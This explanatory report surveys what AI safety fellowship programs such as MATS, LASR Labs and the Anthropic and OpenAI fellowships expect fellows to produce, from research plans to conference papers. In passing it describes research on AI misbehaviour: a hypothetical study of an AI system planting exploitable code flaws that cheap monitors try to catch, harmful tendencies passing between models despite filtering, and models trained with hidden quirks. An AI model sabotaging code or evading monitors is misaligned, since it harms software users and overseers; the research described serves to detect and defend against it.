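# What alignment fellowship programs expect their fellows to produce

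## What are alignment fellowships, and what counts as an output?

An alignment fellowship is a research placement for newcomers to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Strictly speaking, alignment is the part of that field concerned with getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The programs use the word loosely, and several also take projects on AI governance, computer security or biosecurity. Each fellow works on a project for a few months under a more experienced researcher, called a mentor. MATS used to call fellows scholars, SPAR calls them mentees, and LASR Labs calls mentors supervisors.

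The programs exist mainly to move people into AI safety jobs, and the work fellows produce helps them get those jobs. LASR Labs promises applicants a published result and evidence that they can do research. Formal entry requirements are low, but places are competitive. Anthropic doesn't require a doctorate, machine learning experience or earlier papers, and has taken fellows from physics and mathematics. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026) repeats a May 2026 estimate that acceptance rates are 3–10% for the selective full-time programs, closer to 20% for the part-time remote ones, and about 1.6% for Anthropic's.

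### Five programs

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a nonprofit that brings fellows to Berkeley and London to work full-time on individual projects with one or more mentors. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* announcement, that cohort was its largest to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The *Autumn 2026* program was shorter, at ten weeks, and the cohort starting in January 2027 returns to twelve weeks. MATS pays fellows in the January cohort $6,400 a month and covers their housing, meals and travel. It also gives technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for compute (rented processors for running experiments).

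LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) is also full-time and in person, but its fellows work in teams of three or four. The next round runs from 11 January to 9 April 2027, and each participant receives £15,000 plus food, office space and flights. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, run by the AI company that makes the Claude models, fellows spend four months on empirical questions that fit the company's research priorities. They receive a stipend and roughly $15,000 a month for compute.

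The other two programs are online and part-time. Kairos, an organisation that also supports university AI safety groups, runs SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research). In spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 three-month projects, which typically took 5 to 20 hours a week. Mentees are volunteers, and SPAR told them in a 2025 FAQ to assume they would not be paid.

At AI Safety Camp, a project lead proposes a project, picks a team from the applicants and works alongside them, with no separate mentor. Leads of research projects need some experience, but one year of a PhD or an earlier camp is enough. When AI Safety Camp recruited leads for its 11th edition (January to April 2026), it had no money for stipends.

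| Program | Organiser | Length | Hours per week | Team or individual | Latest cohort size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | MATS Research | 10–12 weeks | 40 | Individual project with a mentor | 120 fellows (Summer 2026, as announced) |
| LASR Labs | LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Full-time | Teams of 3–4 | No total in the Winter 2027 call |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic | 4 months | Not stated in the latest call | Fellow with Anthropic mentors | No single-cohort figure; over 200 fellows since early 2025 |
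| SPAR | Kairos | 3 months | 5–20 | Groups under a mentor | 309 mentees on 80 projects (Fall 2025) |
| AI Safety Camp | The camp's own organisers | 3 months | At least 10 for project leads | Teams under a project lead | 27 projects (January–April 2026) |

*AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*, a third-party events listing from Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker, gives a total of 27 projects and a time commitment of ten hours a week for team members.

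The five programs are similar in length but differ greatly in working hours. A fellow works 480 hours over twelve weeks at MATS, 65 to 260 hours over three months at SPAR, and 140 hours over fourteen weeks at AI Safety Camp. A four-person LASR Labs team has about 2,000 hours in total for a single paper, if full-time there means 40 hours a week, as it does at MATS. Comparisons of what fellows produce should probably start from these numbers, since a SPAR mentee at the low end has less time in total than a MATS fellow has in two weeks.

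Fellows in the full-time programs often spend the first days of that time choosing a project. LASR Labs participants spend a "week 0" studying and criticising possible projects before they state their preferences, which leaves twelve weeks for the research. In the MATS stream that Anthropic's researchers lead (a stream is a group of fellows and mentors with a common research agenda), the mentors pitch ideas, fellows try some out for about a week, and projects begin in week two. Other MATS mentors assign a direction. AI Safety Camp chooses its projects beforehand. Leads submit proposals in September, revise them with the organisers' comments by mid-October, and recruit their teams before the camp opens in January.

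Work sometimes continues after a fellowship ends. MATS fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months with funding and mentorship. MATS says that more than 80% of fellows who apply get one, and in an earlier call, for Summer 2026, it said that about 75% of all fellows continue. SPAR and AI Safety Camp teams may also keep working together, but they don't get such funding by default.

### From an internal plan to a conference paper

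An output is anything a project produces that others can inspect, such as a plan, talk, poster, report, forum post, codebase, dataset or paper. Outputs differ in how long they take to make and how many outsiders must approve them before they appear. An internal research plan takes the least time and needs the fewest outside approvals. In it, the fellow explains to the mentor and program staff what the research question is, how they will study it and why the answer would matter. A plan needs no results, so a fellow can write one within weeks of starting, as MATS fellows do midway through the program.

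A fellow normally needs at least some findings to give a talk or present a poster. The audience can ask awkward questions, and at events such as the MATS symposium it includes researchers from outside the project. But the program provides the slot, so fellows can present without passing review, and the results can be rough. An unrecorded talk also leaves little for people who weren't there.

The next step up is a forum post, usually on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a public discussion site that began in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning. It is now one of the main places where people publish and argue about AI safety research, and anyone can open an account and post. The Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for more technical work on alignment. Only members can post to it directly, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. For example, one of AI Safety Camp's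 invitations to project leads is on both sites.

Moderators on LessWrong screen new users' first contributions but do not referee research, so an author with an established account can publish a post the day they finish it. Any review comes afterwards, from readers who vote and comment. This review can be thorough, but a post may get little or none. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, which Garg posted on 2 December 2026, surveyed the projects on offer at MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and a similar program called Pivotal. Soon after publication it had a score of 4 and no comments. Publication on LessWrong is therefore very little evidence that anyone competent has checked a fellow's work, and a reader has to look at the discussion underneath.

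A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly without peer review, usually on arXiv, a free online archive. Moderators there check that a submission is on topic and has the form of a scholarly article, but they don't assess whether its conclusions are right. A preprint therefore gets little more outside review than a forum post. It takes more work to produce, mostly in the writing, because it needs a survey of related work, a full account of the methods and enough experiments to satisfy a sceptical specialist, none of which a post requires. Academics can also cite a preprint much more easily than a post.

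The workshop paper is the first type of output to go through formal peer review. Workshops are one- or two-day events on a narrow subject, attached to a large conference. Their organisers run a quick review that typically takes about a month. Many workshops publish no formal proceedings, so authors can later submit a fuller version of the paper to a main conference.

The standard for a main conference paper is much higher. The leading venues in machine learning are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which matter more in the field than journals do. Several reviewers score each paper, the authors reply to the criticisms, and a senior reviewer recommends a decision. NeurIPS accepted roughly a quarter of its submissions in 2025. The process is slow because thousands of papers go through it together on a fixed timetable. NeurIPS 2025 stopped taking papers in mid-May and announced its decisions in the second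 half of September. ICLR usually takes papers in late September and announces decisions in January. A MATS fellow who finished in August and submitted to ICLR would hear back about five months after leaving the program.

Because of that timetable, a three-month program can require its fellows to submit a paper before they leave, but it can't sensibly require acceptance, since outside reviewers decide that after the program ends.

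This ordering is rough. A careful forum post may rest on more work than a hasty workshop paper, and a single project can pass through every stage from plan to conference. Some outputs don't fit the sequence at all. The projects AI Safety Camp listed for its 11th edition included one whose lead expected "a LessWrong post or sequence", another that planned a simulation codebase with dashboards, a short working paper and a checklist for regulators, and a third that aimed to start a YouTube channel and reach 1,000 subscribers. Peer review would be no use for the YouTube channel, and would give regulators only part of the information they need about the second project.

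An interim report is a public write-up of preliminary results from a project that its authors say is unfinished and intend to continue. It can share a format with other outputs, such as a forum post or a summary on a program's website. A midterm report that only the organisers read does not count, because it is not public.

AI Safety Camp published a set of write-ups of this sort after its 2023 edition, in which fourteen teams took part. One came from a team of six under Jeremy Gillen that worked on "soft optimization", which roughly means building AI systems that pursue a goal without pushing it to extremes. The teams presented their findings at a closing online weekend, and the organisers then posted the summaries together. Some teams had already published a paper or a post by then, but most were still working, and the organisers told readers to expect more detailed versions later. The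 write-ups are closer to end-of-program summaries than to reports that teams decide to release mid-project, but they meet the definition because the results were public and most of the projects were unfinished.

### Required, encouraged and counted

Programs mention outputs in their rules, advertisements and claims about impact, but often not the same ones. A required output is one that the rules demand of every fellow or team. An encouraged output is one that the program hopes for, helps with or presents as normal, but doesn't penalize fellows for not producing. A counted output is one that the program later adds up when it tells funders and applicants what it has achieved.

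SPAR's statements from 2025 show how much these can differ within one program. Its *Mentor* notice, which recruited mentors that summer, described a midterm report and a final report as mandatory. When advertising the fall round to mentees, SPAR did not include those reports among the selling points, but said that most projects result in published papers or preprints. And when Kairos described SPAR's achievements, it cited acceptances at ICML and NeurIPS, coverage in *TIME* magazine and job offers. A mentee who handed in both reports but never wrote a paper would have met the requirements, while doing less than the advertisement presented as usual and, unless a job offer followed, adding nothing to the list of achievements.

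The gap between required and advertised outputs is narrower elsewhere. LASR Labs builds its whole program around a paper, so it requires the same output it advertises. Anthropic's fellows work "with the aim of producing public outputs, like a paper", which makes publication a goal rather than a requirement. But the company reports in the same announcement that over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship, and an applicant could reasonably take that figure as a sign of what it hopes to see. MATS asks for a plan and a presentation, while the track record in its Winter 2027 call lists more than 215 publications and over 17,000 citations.

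Fellows must produce the required outputs during the program, but a publication can be counted long afterwards. MATS says that fellows in its Anthropic-led stream frequently receive funding and mentorship after the program to complete their projects, and that this usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. A fellow in that stream may have only a plan and a poster at the end of the main program, and the paper that MATS eventually counts may not exist until well into the following year.

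## What does MATS ask its fellows to produce?

MATS asks every fellow for a research plan around the middle of the program and a presentation at a symposium at the end. It doesn't ask for a paper. In an older version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the plan and the presentation are requirements, while the project itself "may result in a paper submission or blog post".

MATS does not require fellows to draft a paper by the end of the main program, but it helps those who want to publish. MATS (2026) told applicants for the Summer 2026 cohort that its research managers, who check in regularly with fellows and mentors, can help with conference submissions and advise on publication. It also discouraged people who want "a structured curriculum with clear assignments" from applying, which fits a program with only two formal milestones.

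### The research plan

According to MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), fellows in the Summer 2024 cohort had to submit a research plan of roughly two to five pages by Friday 19 July. That was the end of the fifth week of a ten-week program, going by the dates in MATS's *Program Overview*. MATS estimated that the plan would take 5 to 8 hours, at most 2% of the 400 hours a full-time fellow works in ten weeks. Fellows could use bullet points, leave questions open and submit one plan for a whole team.

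A plan began with a project description of up to 120 characters and an abstract of up to 1,000. The fellow then described a threat model, which is a plausible way that advanced AI could cause serious harm, and a theory of change, which is the steps by which the project might make that harm less likely. After that, the fellow listed the activities and outputs planned for the rest of the program and briefly described what research might follow the program.

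MATS modelled the plan on an ideal grant application to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which funds work on AI safety and other risks to humanity's long-term future. At the time, fellows who wanted to stay for the extension phase needed money from a funder such as the LTFF, and they could reuse much of the plan when they applied. MATS thought the exercise was also worthwhile for the other fellows, because researchers have to persuade funders and colleagues that their work matters.

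Graders marked the plan out of 100.

| Part of the plan | Points | What graders looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model or risk factor | 20 | An explanation of how much the project could reduce the risk, whether it is feasible, and whether others are neglecting the approach |
| Theory of change | 40 | A reasonable route from the research to a lower risk, with the main assumptions stated, and plans for dealing with possible failures or misuse |
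| Planned activities and outputs | 40 | Specific activities and outputs, enough time and resources to complete them, a tentative timeline, and a fallback if the work goes badly |

So 60 of the 100 points were for justifying the project, and 40 were for what the fellow would do. This is probably because of the grant application model. A funder reading about a project for the first time needs to know why it matters, whereas a mentor who has already agreed to it would presumably care more about the experiments.

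The last 40 points bear on publication. MATS's examples of specific outputs were a paper or report submission, a LessWrong post, policy memos, talks and white papers. Its examples of timeline items also included a paper or report submission, alongside an LTFF grant and the symposium talk. Fellows could therefore earn marks by promising a publication by a certain date, or earn the same marks by promising a policy memo and a talk, provided that the memo and talk were specific and achievable in the time available.

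To illustrate how the marking might work, suppose a fellow wants to know whether a small, cheap AI model can check code written by a larger model and catch security flaws the larger model inserted on purpose. The threat model is that companies let AI systems write most of their software, and a system with harmful goals plants flaws it can exploit later. The theory of change is that developers could afford to run cheap checks on every code change if they work, and would know not to rely on them if they don't. The fellow admits that flaws a model inserts on instruction may look different from flaws a hostile system would choose. The fellow will build 200 test programs by 31 July and try three checking models on them by 14 August. The fellow will then give the symposium talk in the final week, publish a LessWrong post by 15 September and submit a conference paper by 1 October.

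MATS didn't divide the points within each part any further, so these marks are only a guess at what a reasonable grader would give:

- **Threat model: 14 out of 20.** The plan explains why the problem is important, and existing models make it possible to study. But the fellow doesn't mention whether anyone else is already working on it.
- **Theory of change: 28 out of 40.** The route from result to benefit makes sense, and the fellow states an important assumption. However, a public collection of well-hidden security flaws could help attackers, and the plan ignores this.
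- **Planned activities and outputs: 34 out of 40.** Everything is specific and has a date. The fellow loses a few points for not explaining what happens if the test programs take longer to build than expected.

The total is 76. If the same fellow had written only "run experiments on code checking, then write up anything interesting", the research idea would be just as good, but a grader couldn't tell what would be finished or when, and might take off another 15 or 20 points. Replacing the conference paper with a longer LessWrong post probably wouldn't lower the score. The scoring gave fellows a reason to commit to an output and a deadline, but no particular reason to choose a paper.

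The median score was also 76 in the Winter 2023–24 cohort, when MATS used a rubric with the same three parts and weights. Ten former fellows graded the plans. The median marks were 15 out of 20 for the threat model and 32 out of 40 for each of the other two parts, so no part stood out as a common weakness.

MATS used these grades to give fellows feedback, to measure its own performance and, occasionally, to help decide who got into the extension phase. In Summer 2024 the mentor's assessment was still the main criterion for the extension, although MATS told fellows to assume their mentor would read the plan and consider it.

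### The symposium

In Winter 2023–24, fellows gave ten-minute talks on their projects over two days to an audience of other fellows, MATS staff and alumni, and AI safety researchers from the San Francisco Bay Area. The audience scored each talk out of 100, with up to 50 points for what the research was, 30 for why it mattered and 20 for style. The median score was 86. Talks got 15 evaluations on average, and each got at least four.

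The higher scores for talks don't mean that fellows were better at talks than at plans. Different people marked the two on different criteria, and an audience that includes a fellow's friends is likely to be more generous than alumni whom MATS has hired as graders. Whether a high score on either predicts good research later is a separate question.

By 2025, most fellows presented a poster instead of giving a talk. At that summer's symposium on 22 August, MATS (2025) invited ten teams from a cohort of 98 fellows to give talks, and every fellow contributed to the poster session. The format probably changed because the program had grown, since 98 ten-minute talks would take more than 16 hours. MATS described the talks as "based on" the mid-program research plans, which could mean that it used the plans to choose the speakers, or just that the speakers talked about the projects they had planned.

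The August 2025 posters show how far projects had got after ten weeks. Kai Fronsdal presented Petri, a working tool that lets researchers spend 10 to 20 minutes testing an idea about how an AI model misbehaves, instead of weeks building a test by hand. Krishna Patel had confined a model's knowledge of French to particular parts of its network, as practice for confining dangerous knowledge, and still planned to try more realistic subjects. Joie Zhang's summary described a paper that "will draw scaling laws" for how AI models persuade weaker ones. Alex Kastner's project was a written scenario in which the head of a leading AI company uses its systems to seize power. After ten weeks, MATS could reasonably expect a poster from each of these fellows, but not a finished paper from all of them.

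The symposium on 28 March 2026 had the same format. MATS (2026) selected eight teams from a cohort of 87 fellows to give talks, though one team couldn't present on the day and contributed only a poster. There were 54 posters, fewer than the number of fellows because many worked in teams. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) had the most posters, with 17, and security had the fewest, with four. MATS put the posters in an online gallery and recordings of the talks on YouTube, so even fellows who never write a paper have some public work, although a poster contains far less detail.

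### The 2026 cohorts

MATS kept the two milestones in 2026 but described them more loosely. For the Summer 2026 cohort, MATS said that the first milestone had previously been a project proposal or research plan, and that the second was a poster at the symposium. MATS wrote on its Autumn 2026 page that fellows "traditionally" submit a research plan midway and present their research at the end, and it used the same sentence in its *Frequently asked questions* for the cohort starting in January 2027. This description no longer includes the word "required" or the remark that a project may lead to a paper or blog post.

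MATS gives another description on the page for its *Summer 2022* program, which must have been updated since then because it mentions an extension phase starting in December 2026. According to that page, MATS expects a report by the middle of the program and "a tangible research output" by the end. It says this output has been a symposium presentation in past cohorts, though a forum post or a codebase would presumably count too. All of these versions let MATS change the milestones for a particular cohort, and none requires a paper.

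| Cohort | Written milestone | Presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | Research plan, halfway through | Ten-minute talks, scored by the audience |
| Summer 2024 | Research plan of 2–5 pages, due in week 5 | Short talk |
| Summer 2025 | Research plan, mid-program | Posters from every fellow, talks by 10 invited teams |
| Winter 2026 | Research plan, mid-program | Posters from every fellow, talks by selected teams |
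| Summer 2026 | Project proposal or research plan | Poster |
| Autumn 2026 | "Traditionally" a research plan, midway | "Traditionally" a symposium presentation |

MATS changed its schedule more than its milestones. MATS (2026) announced three fellowships a year instead of two, and the ten-week program in Autumn 2026 was its first in that season. It also added a biosecurity track and a track for people who want to start organisations or build the field in other ways. Its general description of the deliverables covers every track, so a fellow preparing to launch a nonprofit would apparently still submit a research plan.

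### Why fellows write their papers in the extension phase

Fellows who want to finish a paper usually do so in the extension phase. MATS reviewed the April to July 2024 extension, which followed the Winter 2023–24 program. Almost all the fellows wanted to stay to continue their research. They felt that their projects had only just gained momentum in the ten weeks of the main program and were still far from publishable results. The extension gave them time to complete their experiments and write, with fewer events to interrupt them. Many said it was often the only part of MATS in which they produced work that outsiders could judge.

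Conference timetables also affected what fellows worked on. The NeurIPS deadline was 22 May, about seven weeks into the extension, and an ICML interpretability workshop had its deadline a week later. MATS imposed almost no structure, so these dates became milestones. About 75% of fellows went on to publish something, counting blog posts and code. Equal shares said their output fell below, met or exceeded what they had hoped for. This evidence comes from interviews and from surveys that about half of the 36 fellows answered, so it may not represent all of them. But the fellows' explanation is plausible, because ten weeks leaves little time once a fellow has chosen a project and learned the methods.

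To enter that extension, fellows needed their mentor's endorsement, a high-quality research plan and independent funding. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied (72%). The funding condition gave outsiders a say in who continued, which MATS valued as an external check on the research. The LTFF funded 30 of the 42 fellows who applied to it, and five others in the cohort already had grants they could use.

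MATS has since taken over the funding and lengthened the extension from about 4 months to between 6 and 12. It now arranges a stipend, housing and compute for everyone it accepts. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers $7,680 a month during the extension, 20% more than in the main program. Mentors' endorsements still count, but for the Summer 2026 cohort, MATS combined them with a double-blind review of the program milestones. The plan and poster can therefore help a fellow get a much longer period of paid research, even though neither has to contain publishable results.

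The extension now takes up more research time than the main program, and MATS estimates that it accounts for about 60% of the total time fellows spend at MATS. If three-quarters of fellows extend for six months, the extension averages 19.5 weeks per fellow, against 12 weeks for the main program, or 62% of the total. If those fellows all extended for a full year, it would be 76%. Most of the work MATS supports is therefore not included in what fellows have produced by the symposium.

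### Mentors can ask for more

A fellow's mentor may have much more specific expectations than MATS. For example, Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised dozens of MATS fellows, has applicants produce research as part of his selection process. For the cohort that began in January 2026, applicants had to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem and send him a write-up of what they had learned. The best 32 or so then joined a five-week online exploration phase, which ended with two weeks of full-time research in pairs. Nanda chose about eight of them for the main program, largely based on those short projects.

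He kept this format for the next cohort. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) scheduled the exploration phase for 2 February to 6 March, again with about 32 places, and the main program for 1 June to 21 August, again with about 8. Before these fellows wrote a research plan for MATS, they had completed an application project and a two-week research project.

In the main program, Nanda's fellows work in pairs to write a paper, and he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. He tells applicants that a typical fellow publishes at least one paper as joint first author at a leading machine learning conference, but that his priority is to help fellows do great research and publishing is a bonus. Fellows often use the extension phase to finish the paper and sometimes to publish another. In Summer 2025, Nanda also helped eight to ten people who had not gone on from the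 exploration phase to the main program with him write papers based on their two-week projects.

Expectations vary a lot between mentors. Fellows in the Anthropic-led stream usually end up with a paper too, but often after the program. In MATS's *Policy and Governance* track, the mentor of a stream on how governments adopt AI expects most projects to result in a public report. MATS lists peer-reviewed research among the track's end-of-program outputs, which is ambitious given how slowly the main conferences review papers. MATS told applicants that in the Summer 2026 cohort, most fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, would work on several projects rather than just one. Arthur Conmy, who tests whether interpretability methods are useful for safety, told applicants that executing projects quickly was "highly important".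 Applicants who want to know what they will have to produce should probably pay more attention to the mentor's description than to the program's.

### Do the milestones take time from research?

The plan and the presentation are extra work for a fellow who is writing a paper with a mentor. In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programs and asked whether the program had made any of their outcomes worse. One former fellow complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk "took quite a bit of time away from research". In the Summer 2024 assignment, MATS told fellows that the plan "should not get in the way of conducting research" and was meant to help them think critically about their projects.

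The complaint is weak evidence against that assignment. It comes from one of 72 respondents, many of whom reported no negative effects, and that person attended MATS no later than the summer of 2023, before the 2024 version. But the estimate of 5 to 8 hours may be too low for some fellows. MATS acknowledged that some might work on their plans for "significantly longer", and it encouraged them to consult their mentors and share drafts, which also takes time. Even 20 hours would be only half a working week, but fellows have to find those hours in the middle of a short program, when they may have experiments to run.

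The research plan also helped fellows who had to raise their own money. At the start of the Winter 2023–24 program, 69% of fellows lacked confidence in their ability to submit a grant proposal. By the end, 82% felt confident. MATS credited much of this change to the plan and its accompanying workshops, although these are fellows' own ratings and they also got practice from making real applications. Many reused parts of their plans in applications to the LTFF, so they would have had to do some of the writing anyway.

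That benefit is smaller now that MATS pays for the extension. A fellow with a paper to finish no longer needs to persuade a grantmaker, and might be better off writing a shorter plan that focuses on the experiments. The best remaining reason to write the longer version carefully is that MATS's reviewers may read it when they decide who can stay.

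## What do LASR Labs and the fellowships run by AI labs ask for?

A LASR Labs team has to submit a paper, unlike MATS fellows, who can finish the main program without writing one. In its Winter 2027 call, LASR Labs says that every team works toward an academic paper, and contrasts itself with programs that offer individual mentorship or open-ended exploration. Anthropic and OpenAI want fellows in their own programs to finish with a piece of research. Both give a paper as their first example, but neither requires one.

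### A paper in twelve weeks

LASR's Winter 2027 round starts on 11 January with week 0, when fellows compare a handful of possible projects. It spends a week on this because equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. LASR then puts the fellows into teams of three or four.

Each team then has twelve weeks, until 9 April, to write and submit a paper. LASR accepts a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper. The standards for these differ widely, and a team can meet the requirement by posting a preprint, which needs no peer review.

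The timetable suits some conferences better than others. If NeurIPS keeps its mid-May deadline in 2027, a winter team will have about five weeks after the program ends to improve its paper. The Summer 2026 LASR Labs round, which ran from 20 July to 16 October, was less convenient for ICLR because teams would still have had about three weeks of research left at the late-September deadline.

LASR has barely changed the requirement since 2024. That summer, fellows chose among about twelve projects in the first week and then had eleven weeks for the paper. By Summer 2025, LASR had adopted its current thirteen-week timetable. The support has changed more, and LASR now offers guidance on automating research workflows as well as workshops on writing and engineering. A team may therefore get through more experiments in its twelve weeks than the 2024 teams could in eleven. In 2024, fellows could skip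 all the support except "accountability", which presumably meant regular checks on whether the paper was on schedule.

It's less clear whether teams still have to write a blog post. For the Summer 2024 round, LASR Labs told applicants that teams would "publish a paper and accompanying blog post". The LASR Labs website still mentioned the post for the Winter 2026 round, but the separate calls for Summer 2025, Summer 2026 and Winter 2027 mention only the paper. Because the website and the calls have differed before, the post's absence from the latest call doesn't prove that LASR has dropped it. The safest reading is that LASR requires only the paper, though teams customarily write a post too.

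LASR promises applicants a published result, which may be only a preprint, although its teams have also had papers accepted at workshops and main conferences. A team paper may not be good evidence that one person can do research. LASR teams can share the credit equally, and in two recent papers all four fellows are joint first authors. Each of them can put a first-authored paper on a CV, but an employer would have to ask the mentor who designed the experiments and who wrote the code.

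### One team's paper, from July 2024 to December 2025

The Summer 2024 program ran from 1 July to 20 September, and one team posted its preprint, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), on 22 September. The team studied sparse autoencoders, which are tools that try to separate a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. For example, one part might respond to words that start with S. The team found that such a part could work on most words but fail on others for no obvious reason. In one case, the part that detected words starting with S did not respond to "short" because another part, which detected the word "short", responded instead. The team called this feature absorption.

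The team also wrote the blog post. On LessWrong, *A is for Absorption* is a short summary that credits LASR Labs, names Joseph Bloom as the team's mentor and refers readers to the paper for technical details. Readers asked careful questions and suggested further experiments, and the team replied at length. One reader said they had read only the post. That is a decent argument for writing one, since a preprint alone might not have reached that reader.

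The discussion also shows what the team hadn't finished in eleven weeks. Bloom regretted not getting to one possible explanation. Another author hoped to test the team's ideas on toy models, small artificial examples where researchers know the right answer in advance. The paper now includes those toy models and a proof that absorption improves the autoencoder's score on its own training objective. It also covers Llama 3.2, which Meta released three days after the first preprint.

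The claims also became stronger. In the version accepted by a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) suggested that absorption was a fundamental problem with training autoencoders to use as few parts as possible at once. The NeurIPS 2025 version showed that this training causes absorption whenever one feature always comes with another, as "short" always comes with "starts with S". NeurIPS gave that version an oral presentation, which few accepted papers get, more than 14 months after the program ended.

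The team produced a real finding by LASR's deadline, but needed another year to produce the more convincing version. This example makes LASR look better than a typical project would, because most preprints never become oral presentations, and a team whose members all start new jobs in October may not have time to improve its preprint.

A more recent team took longer to post its paper. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 AI models to have harmless quirks, such as believing false facts about baking cakes, and then tested how easily researchers' tools could detect the quirks. They found that ease of detection depended heavily on how they had trained the model. The fellows were probably in the Winter 2026 round, since LASR listed their mentor, Stefan Heimersheim, for that round. The round ended in April and the preprint appeared in July,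 though the team may have submitted the paper to a conference or workshop in between.

The team also released its models, training data and code, which let other researchers find a problem they could not have found by reading the paper. By October, *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) had re-examined 19 of the models and found that some training methods had damaged their ability to hold an ordinary conversation. One of the cake-baking models got stuck repeating itself. The team had checked a sample of outputs for incoherent text, and only one model had failed.

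All four fellows and Heimersheim also published a follow-up on LessWrong, *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model* (Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues), which they called a focused extension of their LASR project. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) dates it to 28 August. They showed that one of the detection tools often misses a quirk if researchers build the tool from a model that already has that quirk. The post reported a new result and had a different first author, so it served a different purpose from the summary that LASR described in 2024.

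### How Anthropic's expectation has changed

When Anthropic announced its fellowship in 2024, it set a more individual target than LASR's. It wanted every fellow to produce a research paper as first or joint first author within six months. Anthropic has since shortened the program and loosened the target.

| Announcement | Length | Output Anthropic hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 pilot, starting March 2025 | 6 months | A first-authored or co-first-authored paper from every fellow |
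| Mid-2025 UK posting, for October 2025 | About 2 months, possibly 4 more | A public output, for example a paper submission |
| Posting for May and July 2026 | 4 months, possibly longer | A public output, for example a paper submission |
| Latest call, for January 2027 | 4 months | "Public outputs, like a paper" |

Anthropic made its biggest change in mid-2025, when it began describing a paper as an example of what fellows might produce instead of the target. It also stopped mentioning first authorship or what every fellow should achieve. Anthropic didn't explain the change, but the program's new length is a likely reason. Fellows would choose projects in the second half of October and hear in mid-December whether they could stay until April, depending on how well the collaboration was going. Few newcomers could write a good paper in those eight weeks, so Anthropic must have based many of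 these decisions on unfinished work. Fellows had a third as long as the pilot fellows unless they got the extension, which gave them about the same amount of time.

For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with a guaranteed four months. It kept the looser wording even though a fellow could now more realistically finish a paper. The program's growth may partly explain this, since a first-authored paper is much easier to promise to a dozen people whose mentors have time to rescue a failing project. Anthropic planned the pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, and more than 200 have now taken part.

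The program also covers more subjects than it used to. In March 2026, Anthropic still described its purpose as accelerating AI safety research and fostering research talent. The University of Chicago's later *Anthropic Fellows Program* listing gives a broader purpose, fostering "AI research and engineering talent". By September the program had five tracks, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026): safety, security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy.

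Anthropic asked security fellows in the 2026 cohorts for a public output, such as a paper submission, and uses almost the same sentence for economics and policy fellows starting in January 2027. The only difference is that the economics and policy project doesn't have to be empirical. "Public output" is a sensible phrase for a program this varied, since a security fellow might produce a working tool and an economist might produce a report.

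None of these announcements makes publication a condition of completing the fellowship. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published, which suggests that many can finish without publishing, though some of the others may still be working on their papers.

### Publishing from outside the company's systems

Anthropic's fellows do most of their research without the company's internal systems. In mid-2025, Anthropic said that fellows would use external infrastructure, such as open-source models and public APIs, which let a researcher's program send requests to a company's model. In its 2026 postings, Anthropic says that fellows will "primarily" use such infrastructure, which allows for exceptions.

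Using open models and public APIs should make publishing easier. A fellow who experiments on a model that anyone can download can publish everything another researcher needs to repeat the work. With a public API, others can repeat it as long as the company keeps offering that model. The results are also less likely to reveal Anthropic's trade secrets, so there should be less to remove before publication. But fellows can't easily study how Anthropic trains its unreleased models, and a finding about a small public model may not apply to a much stronger private one.

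The Alignment Science Blog, where Anthropic's researchers publish technical posts, lists the fellows' projects, and some of their security work appears on the company's Frontier Red Team blog. Many projects also have a paper on arXiv or public code.

The subliminal learning project, by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others, appeared as an arXiv paper and a post on the Alignment Science Blog in July 2025. The researchers made a "teacher" model favor owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to favor owls too. Anthropic reports that harmful tendencies can pass between models in the same way, even when the data is rigorously filtered, but only if the teacher and student started as the same model. Other groups can test the basic experiment without Anthropic's help, because it needs only a model they can train and some lists of numbers.

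The main output of another project was software. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski released a tool that partly reveals the internal steps a language model takes before it answers. Researchers can use it to draw a diagram of those steps, label them, and check their interpretation by changing part of the model's internal activity and seeing whether the answer changes. The current wording covers a tool released without a paper, which would have fallen short of the 2024 target even though other researchers may get more use from it than from most papers.

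### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI started a similar program in 2026. Its first Safety Fellowship runs for almost five months, from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Fellowship*, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it expects fellows to complete a substantial piece of research before the program ends, such as a paper, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) or a dataset. Dawan Africa's *OpenAI announces safety fellowship to advance AI alignment and robustness* quotes more detailed terms, under which fellows work full-time and usually produce a paper submission, a benchmark or a dataset.

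OpenAI's requirement is firmer than Anthropic's, because OpenAI expects an output by a particular date while Anthropic describes an aim. It is more flexible than LASR's rule, since a good dataset would be enough. The dates may suit fellows who want to write a conference paper, as ICML's deadline is usually in late January. OpenAI gives fellows API credits but no access to its internal systems, so the advantages and limits of working from outside apply here too. The first cohort is still under way, so it's too early to know how many fellows will choose to write a paper.

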